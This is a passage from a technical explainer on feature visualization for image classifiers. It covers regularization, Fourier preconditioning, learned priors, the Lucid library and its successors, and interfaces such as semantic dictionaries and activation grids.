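(1 − t) · a₁ + t · a₂

where t runs from 0 to 1. In Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization*, a row of six images runs from a neuron that seems to detect artistic patterns to one that seems to detect lizard eyes. If the group had optimized the six images separately, corresponding objects could have ended up in different places. It therefore made the images share part of their parameterization, and added a small penalty for differences between their activations in a lower layer. The documentation for Lucent suggests that this penalty may be unnecessary, since sharing the parameterization works well by itself.

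These experiments show what can activate two neurons at once, but not whether the network uses that pair as a unit. In a real photograph, hundreds of directions interact. The group wrote that it had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones exist.

### Are neurons better than random directions?

Two earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions about whether single neurons are special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues collected the images that most activated individual units, then did the same for random directions in the same layer. They used held-out images of handwritten digits for one network and ImageNet photographs for AlexNet. In both cases, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. For example, the top images for one random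 direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. The team concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested channels against a fixed list of concepts. They assembled a dataset in which people had labeled colors, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel, they marked the image areas with the top 0.5 percent of its activations and compared them with the areas labeled for each concept. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 4 percent of the union of the two areas. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its channels detected.

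The team applied this to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a version trained to classify scenes. They then rotated the activation space at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old channels, and counted the detected concepts again. The rotated layer detected 80 percent fewer concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation preserves all the information, because the next layer can reverse it and give exactly the same outputs. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the journal version, reports a significant loss for a second network.

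The two studies measured different things. Szegedy's team judged by eye whether a row of images had something in common, and people can find a common feature in many sets of similar pictures. Bau and colleagues' method misses any concept that isn't on the list, but it applies the same standard to both sets of axes, so it gives much better evidence about how often each kind of direction is interpretable. The Google group's experience fell between these two results. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. The group gave no counts, and it chose the random directions in its figure by hand for their interpretability.

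Even if neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, other directions may be easier still. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for such directions by clustering the activations in an early layer of ResNet50, a later image classifier. They scored each direction with an automated measure of how similar the five images that activated it most were. The directions from clustering scored higher than the 256 individual neurons. Even using only the less interpretable half of the neurons, clustering found directions that scored about as well as those from the other half. The automated measure matched people's judgments reasonably well only in the early layers, so the team did not analyze deeper ones, where the Google group had found most of its mixed neurons.

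## Regularization and image parameterization

### High-frequency noise

Even with a good objective, simply following the gradient with respect to the pixels fills the image with high-frequency patterns, in which the color changes sharply from one pixel to the next. According to *Feature Visualization*, carefully tuning the step size does not prevent this. After a long run, some of what the unit normally detects also appears, but the noise dominates.

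The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are also made using the gradient. Many changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. An image for InceptionV1 has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 color values. If the derivative of an activation with respect to each value were 0.001 in size, changing every value by one level out of 255 in the right direction would raise the activation by about 150. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) point out in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* that training on photographs leaves a network's behavior on other kinds of images essentially unspecified. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that networks trained to resist adversarial examples produce this kind of noise less often.

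In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced the fine grain of the noise partly to the layers that shrink the grid. If a detector's window is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every other pixel falls in two windows and the rest fall in one. During backpropagation, each window passes gradient to the pixels it covers, so alternate pixels receive twice as many contributions. In two dimensions, some pixels receive four times as many as others, and the gradient has a checkerboard pattern of strong and weak values. The first layer of InceptionV1 has 7×7 windows two pixels apart, so a pixel away from the edges falls in 9, 12 or 16 of them. Training can in principle find weights that balance this out, but the team found that networks that generate images rarely do so completely.

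Max pooling probably adds a less regular kind of noise, because backpropagation passes gradient only to the position with the largest value in each window.

Olah ran DeepDream twice to test the effect of the image's position, once with the image fixed in place and once with a different shift at each step. The fixed version had severe artifacts, and the shifted version had fewer. The shifts change only how the pixels line up with the network's grid, so some of the noise must depend on that alignment. The team also suggested that uneven gradients might make adversarial examples worse, because small changes to a few pixels would have an outsized effect, but did not investigate this. A year later, the Google group wrote that it still did not fully understand where the patterns come from.

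### Penalizing high frequencies

*Feature Visualization* orders regularization methods by how strongly they constrain the image. An unconstrained search finds adversarial patterns, and the strongest constraint limits the search to real photographs, with all the drawbacks of dataset examples. Between these extremes are penalties on high frequencies, random transformations and learned models of photographs. Weaker constraints produce images unlike any the network receives in use, while stronger ones can introduce objects that only tend to appear alongside a feature.

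The most direct remedy is a penalty on differences between neighboring pixels, called total variation. It first appeared in this field in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), where the task was to reconstruct a photograph from its activations. Leaving out constants, the penalty is

R = Σ ((x[v, u+1] − x[v, u])² + (x[v+1, u] − x[v, u])²)^(β/2)

where v is the row, u is the column, and the sum runs over all pixels and colors. The exponent β determines how the penalty treats edges. Suppose the brightness along a row rises from 0 to 10. With β = 1, one sudden jump costs 10, and so do ten steps of 1. With β = 2, the jump costs 100 and the ten steps still cost 10, so the optimization turns edges into ramps.

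Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the standard choice, β = 1, left isolated spikes in their images. This penalty is small for a spike because the spike's boundary is short and a sharp change adds no more to the penalty than a gradual one of the same size. Raising β to 1.5 or 2 removed the spikes but blurred the picture.

Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image repeatedly during optimization, which in effect penalizes fine detail. An image is a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies carry fine detail. The Fourier transform of the pixels gives each wave a coefficient. Blurring multiplies each coefficient by a factor close to 1 for low frequencies and close to 0 for high ones. A gradient step on a squared penalty, c|z|², also shrinks the coefficient z by a fixed fraction, so repeated blurring has the same effect as a squared penalty whose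 weight c rises with frequency.

These methods also erase real detail, because sharp edges contain high frequencies too. Nguyen and colleagues compared several of them in the supplement to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. Blurring alone removed sharp edges, while total variation alone gave fairly good images. Blurring worked as well as their best earlier method when they combined it with random shifts and reduced the blur during the run. The early steps then settled the overall layout, and the later ones sharpened it.

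The random shifts made images crisper but left unnatural colors and repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. To reduce the repetition, the team first generated a single blurry object and then updated the pixels near the center more often than those at the edges.

In *Class visualization with bilateral filters*, Tyka used a filter that averages each pixel mainly with neighbors of similar color, which preserves strong edges. The Google group considered this only a slight improvement on blurring. The filter still blurs faint texture because it lacks strong edges, which matters for a network with many fur detectors.

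### Random transformations

Instead of penalizing noise, one can look for an image that still activates the unit after small changes. Mordvintsev and colleagues had introduced random shifts, or jitter, with DeepDream, and later work added rotation and scaling. In general, the search is for

x* = arg max E_τ[a(τ(x))]

where τ is a random transformation and E_τ is the average over all of them. The computer doesn't calculate this average. It draws one transformation at each step, computes the gradient for the transformed image, and relies on the many steps to average out. A noise pattern that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid fails after a shift of one pixel, whereas a dog's ear remains a dog's ear.

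According to *Feature Visualization*, even small transformations work very well for images, especially when combined with a penalty on high frequencies. Mahendran and Vedaldi visualized AlexNet's "tree frog" class with and without jitter, and found that jitter produced larger, crisper structures. They argued that jitter, which shifts the image, compensates for the heavy downsampling in early layers because the gradients from different shifts fill in the gaps between pixels.

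Random transformations lower the activation that the search reaches. Fel and colleagues measured this on FlexiViT, a much newer classifier, using the Google group's method. The logit averaged 3.22 with transformations and 12.4 without them. The images made without them were also less like photographs. Their FID, a statistical distance from real images of the same classes, was 312.5, compared with 259.0 for images made with transformations. A feature visualization is therefore deliberately far from the strongest input the search can find, and "the image that maximizes the unit" describes it only loosely.

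### Learned priors

Penalties and transformations use only crude facts about photographs. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead used a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images. Its input was a code, the list of activations that a photograph produces in a late layer of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. The generator was trained to reconstruct the photograph from this code. Its output had to match the original both in its pixels and in its activations in a comparison network, and had to be classified as real by another network that was learning to tell generated images from real ones.

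To visualize a unit h, the team kept all the weights fixed and searched over codes instead of pixels:

y* = arg max h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Here y is the code, G(y) is the image the generator makes from it, and λ was 0.005. The gradient passes from the unit back to the image, then through the generator to the code. The team also kept each number in the code within a range based on the codes of real photographs. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, while codes from the later layer gave coherent scenes, probably because each number in the later layer's code depends on the whole image.

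The results looked far more like photographs than earlier visualizations did, but a realistic detail might come from the generator rather than the unit. The team argued that if the image for "lawn mower" contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit has learned to use grass as context. But lawn mowers mostly appear on grass in the photographs used to train the generator, so it could add grass even if the unit doesn't respond to it.

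The team tested how much of a visualization the generator determines. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered copies. To make the copies, they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them, swapped their color channels, or blurred them. They used the same generator throughout, and it had learned only from normal images. The visualizations of the altered classes still showed cut-up objects, false colors and washed-out detail.

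In another experiment, they took five classes whose visualizations lacked a clear, complete object, including "school bus", and moved the few training photographs with a standard view into separate classes. These made up 2 percent of the "school bus" photographs. After retraining, visualizations of the new school bus class showed whole buses with wheels and windows.

These results rule out the strong version of the objection, that the pictures show only what the generator tends to produce. They don't settle whether the grass under a particular lawn mower comes from the unit, because the altered classes differed from normal photographs in obvious ways across the whole image. The choice of generator also affected the images, which were best for networks with CaffeNet's own design, worse for InceptionV1, and worst for ResNet, a deeper classifier. Faces of people and animals came out badly even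 for CaffeNet, so a missing face could reflect a weakness of the generator.

A learned prior can also take the form of a model that estimates how probable an image is. The search can then maximize the class probability and the probability of the image together, and by Bayes' rule

log P(c | x) + log p(x) = log p(x | c) + log P(c)

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so the search finds the most probable image x for the class c. This is why the Google group thought class probabilities could be a principled objective when a generative model keeps the image realistic. *Feature Visualization* also counts the work of Wei's team as an approximate learned prior, because the team penalized the distance between patches of the generated image and the closest patches in a database of photographs. Separating the network's contribution from the prior's is also a problem with the far stronger image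 generators researchers have used since 2023.

### Preconditioning

The Google group's 2017 article used no learned prior for the images. Its main technical contribution came from methods that smooth the gradient instead of the image, such as the one in Mordvintsev's 2016 notebook. Smoothing the gradient slows the growth of high frequencies, but they can still form if the gradient consistently reinforces them. Olah recognized gradient smoothing as a form of preconditioning, a standard optimization technique that is equivalent to ordinary gradient ascent in different coordinates.

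An image of two neighboring pixels shows the effect. Let the gradient of the activation be (1.0, −0.6), so that ordinary gradient ascent raises the first pixel and lowers the second. This increases the contrast between them, which is how high-frequency noise starts. Now describe the pixels by a sum coordinate s and a difference coordinate d, and scale the difference by 1/4:

x₁ = (s + d/4) / √2
x₂ = (s − d/4) / √2

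By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to s is (1.0 − 0.6)/√2, or about 0.283. The derivative with respect to d is (1.0 + 0.6)/(4√2), also about 0.283. Adding 0.283 to both coordinates changes the pixels by (0.25, 0.15).

| | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | Common part | Opposite part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel coordinates | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | ±0.8 |
| Scaled sum and difference | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.2 | ±0.05 |

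Both pixels now become brighter. The opposite part has shrunk by a factor of 16 because the derivative with respect to d is a quarter as large and a given change in d moves the pixels a quarter as far. The new step still increases the activation, since 1.0 × 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.16 is positive.

The change of coordinates does not move the optima, because every pair of pixel values still corresponds to some s and d, and the derivatives with respect to s and d are both zero exactly where the pixel derivatives are. But it does change the path of the search, which may end at a different optimum when there are many local optima. *Feature Visualization* describes this as stretching and shrinking the basins of attraction, the regions from which the search leads to a given optimum.

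The factor of 16 applies to plain gradient ascent. The Adam optimizer divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradient, which roughly cancels one of the two factors of 1/4. The other remains because the conversion back to pixels happens after Adam computes the step.

For a full image, the Fourier coefficients take the place of the sum and difference:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Here z is the list of numbers being optimized, w contains one scaling factor for each frequency, and F⁻¹ converts the result to pixels. With suitably normalized transforms, a step of plain gradient ascent with step size η changes the pixels by

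Δx = η F⁻¹(w² · F(∇a))

where ∇a is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. Fine detail is much weaker than broad variation in photographs. The group set w so that, in the new coordinates, all frequencies have equal energy, which gives high frequencies small values of w.

A good first choice of coordinates for an optimization problem is one in which the data are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. Neighboring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, but the correlation between a pixel and its left neighbor is about the same everywhere in the image. When correlations depend only on the relative positions of pixels, the Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated, which is a reason to use the Fourier transform in particular.

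The three color channels remain correlated, because a bright patch usually has high values of red, green and blue together. The group measured these correlations in the training photographs and removed them with a Cholesky decomposition, which finds a matrix L such that LLᵀ equals the matrix of correlations. With only red and green, and a correlation of 0.8 between them, the result is

LLᵀ = [1 0.8; 0.8 1], with L = [1 0; 0.8 0.6]

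The optimization adjusts two uncorrelated numbers, and L converts them to red and green. If the gradient is positive for red and zero for green, plain gradient ascent now also increases green, by 0.8 times as much as red. A very saturated color can still form, but only if the gradient keeps pointing toward it.

The direction of steepest ascent is the one that gives the largest gain for a step of fixed length, so it depends on how one measures distance. In the new coordinates, a high-frequency change counts as a long step. If the length of a step is instead the largest change to any single value, the best step changes every value by the same amount, up or down, and the noise gets worse.

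### The published recipe

The images in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.05, using Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colors. At each step, the code applies the following transformations in order before computing the activation:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
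4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The group reported that preconditioning made the images look much better and develop faster, and that adding the transformations improved them further. It acknowledged that the methods are hard to compare fairly because each works best with its own settings.

"Feature Visualization" left open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggests that it moves toward similar images, but very slowly. But with every other regularizer turned off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. The two explanations are compatible. If a run stops after 2,560 steps, anything that slows the growth of noise leaves less of it in the final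 image, even if all the noise would return in an endless run.

*Fast Fourier Color Constancy* (2016), on estimating the color of the light in photographs, showed that scaled Fourier coordinates can reach a lower loss in fewer steps. However, that loss included a penalty designed to match the coordinates, so the result is only loosely comparable to feature visualization. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) presents a method for identifying the objective that produced an image. Images made with pixels, Fourier coefficients and scaled Fourier coefficients differed noticeably in quality, but the method identified the objective equally well from all three. A noisy image can apparently contain as much information about a unit as a clean one, even if people can't read it.

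The recipe works less well on newer networks. Fel and colleagues used it to maximize each of the 1,000 class logits of a vision transformer, a type of classifier that does not rely on stacked convolutional layers. On average, the images had much more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs, which did not happen with older networks such as VGG. The team suggested that the scaling stops working in very deep models and high frequencies eventually appear, which would mean that preconditioning mostly delays the noise.

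Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude, which is the strength of a wave, and a phase, which is its position. A method called MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases. In one comparison, six other classifiers labeled images generated from a version of ResNet. Depending on the classifier, they gave the intended label to between 82 and 97 percent of the MACO images and between 20 and 64 percent of those made with the 2017 recipe. In a test with 174 people, MACO images helped participants predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more, while images from the older recipe gave no significant advantage over having no image.

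A fixed spectrum also has drawbacks. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the spectrum of natural photographs, for example to expose a misleading cue that the network relies on. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts from a real photograph and exaggerates the features in it that a unit responds to. In tests on InceptionV1, MACO gave slightly noisier images with less contrast, and the paper keeps the 2017 parameterization. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* also uses Fourier coefficients, and likewise leaves open whether they change the basins of attraction.

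### Parameterizations other than pixels

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to any process that turns numbers into an image, as long as backpropagation can pass through it. A parameterization can make the search easier or change which optimum it finds, as the Fourier coefficients do. It can also limit the possible images or describe something other than a flat picture.

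One section of the article applies Fourier coefficients to style transfer. Almost everyone used variants of VGG for this because other networks gave poor results. With Fourier coefficients, the team got attractive images from a network that had failed before, and they suspected that checkerboard patterns in the gradient had been part of the problem. Their code also used random transformations, which many other implementations lacked, so the coefficients may not fully explain the improvement.

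The article also explains how sharing parameters aligns a series of images that moves from one neuron to another. Each image i is

P_i = σ(U_i + S)

where U_i belongs to that image alone, S is common to the whole series and usually has a lower resolution, and σ is a function that keeps the values between 0 and 1. The article illustrates the effect with two variables, x and y, that each minimize (z² − 1)². Each can end at 1 or −1. If x starts at 0.3 and y at −0.1, separate searches take x to 1 and y to −1. Now write x = u + s and y = v + s, with s shared. The slope is steeper at x than at y, so the change in s pulls both variables upwards, y crosses zero, and both end at 1. In the same way, eyes in neighboring images tend to form in the same place, and the remaining differences are easier to attribute to the change of objective.

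A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its color. The evolved patterns in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* came from CPPNs. The Google group instead found the weights by backpropagation, passing the gradient through the classifier and the image to the CPPN. Because a CPPN gives a color for any point, it can render the image at any resolution. Changing a weight affects the whole picture, so broad shapes appear before details. The images resemble light paintings, and blending the weights of two CPPNs animates the change from one image to the other. The choice of CPPN strongly affects the look, with deeper ones giving finer detail, so the images are better suited to art than to determining what a unit detects.

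Transparency has a clearer use in research. When the objective is a single neuron, an ordinary visualization fills the whole frame, and a viewer cannot tell which parts matter. The team gave each pixel an opacity α between 0 and 1 and placed the image over a background B:

O = α · I + (1 − α) · B

The classifier receives only the combined image O. The background is new random noise at every step, so the optimization can't rely on it, and a transparent area means that almost anything could go there. Without further changes, the optimization would make the image fully opaque to control every pixel. The team therefore multiplied the objective by (1 − mean α). An activation of 12 with full opacity then scores 0, while an activation of 7 with an average opacity of 0.2 scores 5.6. Only the parts that contribute enough to the activation stay visible. Fel and colleagues later obtained a similar map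 by averaging the gradients that the optimization had already computed.

Finally, the team optimized the surface texture of a three-dimensional rabbit model while keeping its shape fixed. At each step, the program renders the rabbit from a random angle, runs the classifier on the rendered picture, and passes the gradient back to the matching points on the surface. Since every view contributes, the resulting texture has to activate the unit from many angles. Wrapping a finished flat visualization around the model would leave visible seams, and the patterns would vary in size and direction across the body.

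The same procedure works for style transfer, but because each view is optimized separately, a rabbit in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* got stars in every view. Keeping a running average of the style over recent views gave more pleasing results. The team also had one of its designs 3D-printed. In *Rethinking Style Transfer* (2021), Kotovenko, Wright and colleagues later replaced pixels with brushstrokes, which improved the visual quality and gave users more control over the painting.

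## The Lucid library

The code behind these experiments became Lucid, a Python library that uses TensorFlow to visualize neural networks. Mordvintsev wrote the original code and had already published some of it. According to the credits in *Feature Visualization*, he, Olah and Schubert contributed significantly to turning it into a library, and Mordvintsev and Olah introduced its most important abstractions. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* lists the same three people as Lucid's main authors.

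Lucid's GitHub repository dates from 25 January 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Google announced the library on 6 March, together with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The article from November 2017 also links to the repository, so the group must have added that link after publication. Lucid has an Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. In the README, the maintainers describe Lucid as research code and not an official Google product, and warn that, as volunteers, they can't offer much technical support.

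### One call, step by step

Lucid divides a visualization into four parts that a user can change independently. The objective is the number to raise, the parameterization turns a set of numbers into an image, the transformations alter that image at random, and the rendering loop runs the optimization. The tutorial for Lucid starts with a call that sets none of them explicitly except the objective:

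```
model = models.InceptionV1()
model.load_graphdef()
render.render_vis(model, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476")
```

The first two lines load InceptionV1 with its trained weights. The text in quotation marks selects channel 476 of mixed4a. The suffix "pre_relu" means that the code reads the channel's total before the ReLU, so there is still a gradient to follow when the total is negative. Lucid then picks random starting values and repeats these steps 512 times:

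1. The parameterization converts the current Fourier coefficients, with decorrelated colors, into an image of 128×128 pixels.
2. The transformations shift, scale and rotate the image slightly.
3. The network processes the transformed image as far as mixed4a.
4. The objective combines the channel's values at all positions into one number.
5. The loop backpropagates from that number to the coefficients, and the optimizer updates them.

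At the end, Lucid displays the image and prints the step number and the value of the objective, which is 1,150.8 in the tutorial. *Native Objectives*, from the documentation of Lucent, the PyTorch version of Lucid, defines the channel objective as the mean over all positions. For an image of fixed size, the mean and the sum differ only by a constant factor, so the same image maximizes both.

The default of 512 steps is a compromise. The published images took 2,560 steps, and according to Lucid's interpolation notebook, shorter runs give less saturated colors. Users can set one argument to get the longer run, or list several step numbers to save the image at each.

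### Changing one part at a time

The rest of the tutorial changes one part and leaves the others alone. These are the values it prints after 512 steps, all for channels of mixed4a:

| Part changed | Setting | Channel | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Defaults | 476 | 1,151 |
| Objective | A different channel | 465 | 1,785 |
| Objective | Sum of two channels | 476 + 465 | 2,312 |
| Transformations | None | 476 | 2,420 |
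| Transformations | Shifts of up to 2 pixels | 476 | 1,853 |
| Transformations | Padding, larger shifts, scaling and rotation | 476 | 1,196 |
| Parameterization | Pixels | 2 | 809 |
| Parameterization | Fourier coefficients, decorrelated colors | 2 | 1,191 |

Users can combine objectives with plus and minus signs, without writing new optimization code. To maximize two channels together, the user adds their objectives. The result, 2,312, is about 79 percent of what the two channels reached in separate images, because one image has to activate both. To get several different images of the ball detector in mixed5a, Lucid's diversity notebook uses the parameterization to generate four images at once and subtracts 100 times a measure of their similarity from the channel objective.

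Replacing the pixels with Fourier coefficients requires two settings. After the same number of steps, the objective for channel 2 is 47 percent higher than with pixels, which fits the group's observation that images develop faster with Fourier coefficients. This result doesn't show whether the pixel version would catch up in a longer run.

Small differences in the table, such as the gap between 1,151 and 1,196, could easily be chance. The interpolation notebook runs channel 476 twice more with the default parameterization and gets 1,281 and 1,235. The value doubles without transformations, which is too large a change to explain by chance.

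The interpolation notebook better demonstrates why the group separated the parameterization from everything else. It optimizes a row of images that runs from one channel to another. The user can line up features such as eyes along the row by writing a shared parameterization, which takes about ten lines of code, without changing the objective, the network or the rendering loop.

Schubert and his colleagues could also use this setup to quickly test what the channels respond to. In one step, the notebook makes all six images share a single full-resolution picture, and the objective reaches 6,464. In the next, the images share an enlarged 8×8 grid of colors, which can't contain detail much finer than 16 pixels. The objective then reaches only 363, so almost all of the activation depends on finer detail.

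### Ready-made models and imported ones

Networks differ in their layer names, input sizes and input pixel ranges. Lucid's collection of models, the modelzoo, hides most of these differences. From version 0.3, Lucid offered 27 vision models through the same interface, so a user could switch from InceptionV1 to InceptionV4 by changing the model and the layer name.

Users could also import their own networks. In a 2019 guide on the Lucid wiki, Olah lists four facts the library needs: the shape of the input image, the name of the input, the names of the outputs, and the range of pixel values. Lucid can often infer the first three. In the guide's example, it leaves the pixel range for the user to fill in, and Olah calls a wrong range the most common cause of bugs in feature visualization. If a network expects values from 0 to 255 and receives values from 0 to 1, every image it processes is almost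 black, but the code still runs and produces an incorrect picture.

The guide lists several other reasons why features might look strange:

- The user may have exported the version of the network meant for training. Some networks contain batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics of the current images during training and fixed values afterwards.
- The network may have been trained on photographs with extreme random changes of hue, which push it to ignore color.
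- The chosen layer may be a pooling layer, or the output of a residual network after it has added a block's result back to the block's input. Olah recommends visualizing convolutional layers first, and the block's result before the addition.

This matters when someone claims that a network has uninterpretable features, since a wrong setting can give the same impression.

### Notebooks for individual figures

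The group also released notebooks, documents that mix explanations with code the reader can edit and run. They open in Colab, a Google service that runs notebooks in a web browser and provides a free graphics processor. The group released four notebooks for *Feature Visualization*, five for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and six for *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, and later released others for *Activation Atlas*. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, it attached the notebooks to individual diagrams as reference implementations.

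Lucid's regularization notebook reproduces the 2017 article's figures on noise, using channel 452 of mixed4b. It saves the image after 1, 32, 128, 256 and 2,048 steps, and puts the important settings at the top of each block of code. One block has the weights of the penalties on total variation and blur, another the sizes of the random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and a third has switches for preconditioning and transformations. A reader could change a number and see the effect in the same notebook.

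This let readers investigate questions the article had left open, such as whether preconditioning acts as a regularizer. A reader could turn off the transformations, keep the Fourier coefficients, and extend the run from 2,048 steps to 50,000 to see whether the noise comes back.

Other notebooks accept the reader's own photographs. The notebook on semantic dictionaries, which pair each activation with a picture of what the unit detects, takes a layer name and the address of an image. When the reader points at a position in the photograph, Lucid displays pictures of the four channels that respond most strongly there, with a bar for each activation. The pictures are generated in advance because producing them for InceptionV1's several thousand channels takes a few hours on a graphics processor. Using the same display for another network requires generating a new set first.

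### OpenAI Microscope

Even with Lucid, looking up many neurons was slow. In 2020 OpenAI, which by then helped maintain the library, published Microscope, a website with Lucid-generated visualizations of every neuron in several widely studied vision models. Each neuron had its own link, so a researcher could cite a neuron in an article and readers could look at it without running any code.

OpenAI gives the example of a claim that unit 447 in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 detects cars and is built from two units in mixed4b, a wheel detector (unit 373) and a window detector (unit 237). A skeptical reader can follow links to the three units and check whether their pictures look like cars, wheels and windows. Confirming that the car detector is built from the other two also requires examining the weights between them.

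### What TensorFlow 2 broke

Lucid depended on TensorFlow 1, in which a program builds a complete graph of the computation before running it in a session. TensorFlow 2, which Google released in 2019, runs each operation immediately by default and dropped much of the older interface. Lucid's maintainers did not support TensorFlow 2, so once Colab made it the default, users had to add a line at the top of a notebook to select the old version.

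Colab then removed TensorFlow 1, which it stopped supporting on 11 August 2022, according to Google's *Release notes* for the service. Five months earlier, Colab had finished removing Python 2, which some of the published notebooks also need. The tutorial, for instance, builds its list of rotation angles by adding ranges of numbers together, which works in Python 2 but causes an error in Python 3.

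Readers mainly lost the ability to open a figure's notebook and run it without installing anything. The code and articles are still available, and the library still works on a computer with an old installation of TensorFlow 1. But a reader who wants to check a figure now has to recreate that outdated software environment or convert the code. The developers of one fork, a separately maintained copy of Lucid, adapted it to TensorFlow 2 because of Colab's change.

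Work on the original had already slowed. The last release, version 0.3.10, came out on 19 March 2021 under the title *Add CLIP model, minor fixes, and test Github Actions for publishing releases*. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. According to the release note, this was the first release in a while, and its main purpose was to get the publishing system working again. The files are still available from the *lucid 0.3.10* page on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages. The repository was last changed on 6 February 2023, and its owner archived it on 10 April 2024, which made it read-only. In January 2025 it had 4,683 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and 85 unresolved issues.

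### Ports and other libraries

By then many researchers were using PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow. Lucent brings Lucid to PyTorch and keeps its structure, so the call for the same channel is almost identical:

```
render.render_vis(model, "mixed4a:476")
```

Lucent's developers had no affiliation with the group behind Lucid. They credited Lucid's authors with the design, took responsibility for any bugs, and described the package as "pre-alpha", a very early stage of development. According to the release list on piwheels' *torch-lucent* page, the first version appeared on 21 May 2020 and the latest, 0.1.8, on 1 May 2021. Development continued elsewhere for a time, since the installation instructions in Lucent's documentation use code from another developer's GitHub account. The documentation also describes a graphical interface that finds a network's layers automatically and generates images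 for a whole layer with one click.

Other developers included feature visualization in larger packages for explaining neural networks. Xplique, which is based on Lucid, has a documentation page also titled *Feature Visualization* that quotes the 2017 article on when to maximize a neuron and when to maximize a channel. In 2023, Fel's team used Xplique's version of the 2017 recipe as a baseline for MACO. Salesforce's tutorial for its OmniXAI library, *Feature visualization (Tensorflow)*, applies layer, channel, neuron and direction objectives to VGG16 and also refers readers to the 2017 article.

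## Interfaces that combine visualization with attribution, 2018

A feature visualization looks the same for every photograph the network classifies, so it can't show whether a channel affected a particular label. The Google group addressed this problem in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published in March 2018. The work grew out of demonstrations from 2015, in which Mordvintsev combined feature visualizations with activations and dimensionality reduction, which condenses many numbers into a few. In early 2017, Olah generalized these demonstrations and added attribution.

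The team thought researchers were making poor use of existing techniques. Machine learning researchers had developed visualization, attribution and dimensionality reduction separately, with little attention to how people would view the results. Researchers in human-computer interaction had designed rich interfaces for neural networks but rarely built them on these techniques. The most common interface for attribution was the saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to one class. The team objected that a pixel is a poor unit of explanation because its meaning depends on the pixels around it and changes with brightness and contrast. A saliency map also covers only one class at a time and doesn't show what the network detected in the highlighted area.

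### Semantic dictionaries

A semantic dictionary pairs each activation with a visualization of its neuron and sorts the pairs by activation size. For the part of an image showing a Labrador's ear, the first entries for the layer mixed4d might be pictures of a floppy ear, a snout and some fur. When Google announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, it contrasted "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which means very little even to experts, with "the floppy ear detector fired".

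The team represented neurons with pictures instead of word labels, arguing that words lose information. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they detect. Some familiar sights have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network might also learn features that no human language describes. For a network that processes sound, the team suggested using audio clips instead of pictures.

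Viewers still have to interpret a picture. If they see something like a floppy ear, they will probably call it a floppy ear, but they can at least compare that name with the picture.

### Activation grids

A dictionary describes one position at a time. To show a whole layer at once, the team generated an image for each position by maximizing the dot product between that position's activation vector and the activations of the generated image. For mixed4d, this produces a 14×14 grid of small pictures laid over the area of the photograph. A grid for mixed3a consists mostly of edges, while one for mixed4d contains ears, snouts and legs roughly where the animal has them.

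The team scaled the area of each picture by the length of its activation vector to show how strongly the network responded. The pictures alone don't show this, because doubling a vector's length doesn't change which image maximizes the dot product.

*Activation Grids*, a notebook released with the article, explains a problem with generating the pictures independently. One dog snout may face left and the next one right, even when their activation vectors are nearly the same. The remedy is the kind of shared parameterization that the group also used to align interpolations, with one shared part for each group of similar positions:

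image_i = 0.7 · u_i + 0.5 · Σ_j g[i, j] · s_j

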